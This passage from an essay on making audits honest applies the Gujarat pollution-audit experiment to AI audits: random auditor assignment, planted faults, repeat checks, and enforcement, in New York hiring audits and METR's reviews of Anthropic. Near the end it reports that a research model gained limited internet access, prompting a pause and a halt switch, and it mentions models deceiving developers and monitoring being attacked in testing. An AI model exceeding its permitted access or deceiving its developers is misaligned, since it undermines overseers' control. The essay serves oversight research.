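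The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but other things might have changed that year. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineering colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

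In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed price, but does not say whether the repeat checks and the bonus were kept.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system already had the kinds of rules that people now propose for AI auditors: certification, limits on how long one firm may serve a client, and penalties for false reports. It still produced many false reports because plants could choose lenient auditors and the regulator seldom checked their work. Accreditation would close a gap in the White House accord, as Desai argues, but it would not be enough if companies could still choose the accredited firm they liked best. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors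 that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

An outsider who learns an audit's fee can apply the price test by comparing it with an estimate of what the promised work would have cost. If a report claims that two experts reviewed 400 benefit files, but the fee would have paid them for only a day, they can't have read the files carefully.

An outsider can also look for results that cluster just inside a limit. Duflo and colleagues became suspicious of the dust readings from plants in Gujarat because so many were just under the limit. An outsider could plot all the impact ratios published in New York and look for a similar cluster just above 0.8. Such a cluster can have an innocent explanation, since plants might aim to pollute exactly as much as the law allows, and employers might adjust their cut-off until the ratio is acceptable. Repeat checks ruled out the innocent explanation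 in Gujarat. To do the same in New York, an outsider would need the underlying data as well as the published ratios.

Hiring software and benefits decisions resemble the Gujarat case fairly closely. Both involve many similar organisations to audit, numerical results, and enough potential auditors for random assignment to work.

Random assignment of auditors suits frontier AI companies less well, because there are few of them and few groups can assess their models. An auditor also needs months to understand a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in such cases. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that a model will deceive its developer. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but two careful expert teams might disagree about the chance of deception.

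The second difficulty is that someone must act on the findings. If Gujarat's regulator had never closed a plant, accurate reports would probably have changed little. Similarly, if an AI auditor's findings go to nobody with power over the system, the new rules may make the auditor's reports more honest but no more effective.

Random assignment didn't solve the problem of missing audits. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new rules filed no audit, about the same share as under the old system. Some had closed or were exempt, but others may have been hiding something. Better auditors can't fix this problem, which resembles New York's null compliance.

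### Raw records or summaries

Lam and colleagues distinguish two ways of auditing. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the company tests the system and submits documents, and the auditor judges whether the testing was good enough. The researchers based their own procedure on indirect verification, which is cheaper at scale. They argue that it can also make the auditor more independent, because people who run a test are poorly placed to judge their own work.

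The argument is reasonable for an honest but sloppy company, but it fails if the documents are false or leave out the bad cases, because the auditor relies on them. An indirect audit of the Gujarat plants could have found a complete set of forms with plausible readings. The researchers concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor can combine the two by reviewing the company's tests and then redoing a random sample of them from the raw log.

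*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that when auditors send their own inputs to a system and record the answers, they know that the answers came from that system. Several people may have handled a log or report before an auditor sees it. But such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, so an auditor also needs documents and interviews.

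### Planted faults

An auditor can hide known faults among real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. At the benefits office, the auditor might copy 50 closed files, change one detail in each so the recommendation is wrong, and use invented names so no real claimant loses money.

If reviewers catch 35 of the 50 planted faults, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. An office that promised to catch 90% has failed, while a promise of 80% is just compatible with the result. If reviewers caught 140 of 200 planted faults, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%, and the office would have failed to meet the 80% promise too.

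The average catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted faults, or 70%. If 25 of the faults resembled errors the office had seen before and reviewers caught all of those, they caught only 10 of the 25 new kinds, or 40%, and the office has no rules for the new kinds. An outsider should therefore ask who invented the faults, because staff who plant their own will tend to choose the kinds they already look for.

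The auditor can also track the planted faults through the pipeline to correction. If reviewers flag 35 of 50 faults, confirm 30 as errors and get 20 corrected by the deadline, the office has repaired 40% of the planted faults. If the office reported only the share flagged, the figure would be 70%.

A theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), cited by Duflo and colleagues, proposes that an employer should sometimes secretly change conditions to see whether the person paid to watch reports the change. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to do this in Gujarat, because pollution varied by itself and the colleges could measure it. Planting violations is more useful in AI systems, where they are often so rare that an auditor would wait months for one to occur naturally.

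Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are, just as Gujarat's auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be rechecked. Managers should not see the list either, because a manager whose bonus depends on the result has a reason to pass on hints.

### A second auditor

If two honest auditors each draw 400 random decisions from the same office, one could easily find seven errors and the other thirteen, so a difference in totals proves little. A better check is for the second auditor to decide some of the same files again without seeing the first auditor's verdicts. For an AI system, the second auditor also needs the logged inputs and the same version of the model, or the two may be judging different systems.

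The second auditor can repeat a random sample of the readings instead of all of them. If they repeat 20%, they have an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten falsified readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but only about an even chance if three were falsified (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). They would miss a single falsified reading 80% of the time, so this method is better at catching habitual cheating than one well-chosen lie.

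Most outsiders can't commission a second audit, but they can ask whether anyone has. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of auditors' work and publish the results. Insurers might be particularly interested, since they lose money if a reassuring audit is wrong.

### What happens after a finding

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in software. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% of the flaws were marked as fixed.

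Maintainers did not necessarily ignore the other 96%. Many reports may have been recent, some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and others may have judged a flaw harmless. A fair comparison would look at flaws of the same age and severity, for example by measuring the share of serious flaws that maintainers repaired within 90 days. But the figures show that a tool creates a queue when it finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The people making the repairs often don't work for the company that found the flaws.

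The ledger also passes one of the tests, because it reports repairs as well as the number of flaws found. A company that wanted only to look good would have left out the repairs.

Stopping a system is a stronger consequence than repairing it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is similar to planting faults.

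An eleven-day pause is disruptive enough to suggest that somebody at OpenAI has real authority to stop the work. The 35-second figure is less informative because it is measured from the order to pause. If nobody notices a problem for 72 days, as happened with Anthropic's false tip, a fast switch makes very little difference. An outsider would want to know the time from the first sign of trouble to the order, measured in unannounced drills. OpenAI itself decided both to pause and to resume, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if an outside auditor asked for a halt and the company disagreed.

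Public pressure sometimes works without formal power. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini's repeat audit of face-classification software, retested the three companies named in the first audit and added two that had not been named. The three named companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women to between 2% and 17%, while Amazon's software misclassified 31% of them and Kairos's 23%. This comparison is better evidence that naming companies works than the fall in error rates alone, but the researchers tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether they had been improving too.

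Later changes are harder to credit to the audits. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Amazon suspended police use of its software the same week, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. A broader review, *AI Auditing* (2024), by Birhane, Steed and colleagues, covered audits by regulators, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Publicly naming a company works best when it has a reputation to lose and readers can easily understand the fault, but few newspapers would report an outdated page in a benefits office's rulebook.

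The most common failure is probably that a finding is written down and everyone agrees with it, but nobody has the job of fixing it. New York's department never checked whether employers had fixed the faults it did pursue. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, a platform has a month to say what it will do about each recommendation, so an outsider at least has a date and a promise to compare with what happens.

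### New York's audits and METR's reviews

The same tests give quite different results for the audits of hiring software in New York and for METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic.

| Test | New York's hiring audits | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Could it have come out badly? | Hardly; a ratio can be low, but the law sets no pass mark and an employer can hide the report | Yes; METR called evidence inadequate and thought a threshold had plausibly been crossed |
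| Who chooses and pays? | The employer or the vendor | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no fee but accepts free access and computing credits |
| Raw records? | Sometimes; other audits use pooled or invented data | Only the company's report in October; much internal data in November, but no customer data |
| Planted faults? | None required | Partly; a METR employee attacked the monitoring and found new weaknesses, but there is no published catch rate |
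| Second auditor? | None required; the comptroller's second look at 32 companies found 17 possible violations where the city had found one | None with the same access, and redactions prevent readers from checking |
| Repairs by a date? | None required | No deadline for a response |
| Can anyone stop the system? | Nobody under this law | Only Anthropic |

METR does much better on the first test, and it has published information in its reviews that Anthropic had not. The two arrangements are almost equally weak on the last three tests. Even if METR is right about a danger, it has to rely on the company to act.

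New York could adopt most of the Gujarat rules, because it has many employers and a second auditor can recalculate a result from the same records. The city could keep a register of covered employers, assign each one an auditor at random, charge a flat fee and have somebody repeat one audit in five. This would probably need new legislation, and employers that never register would still be the largest gap.

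Random assignment would do little for Anthropic, since METR is the only evaluator with that level of access. But the company could reply publicly to each finding within about 30 days, stating what it will change and by when, or why it will change nothing. This would take little effort, and readers could check a year later whether Anthropic had made the promised changes.
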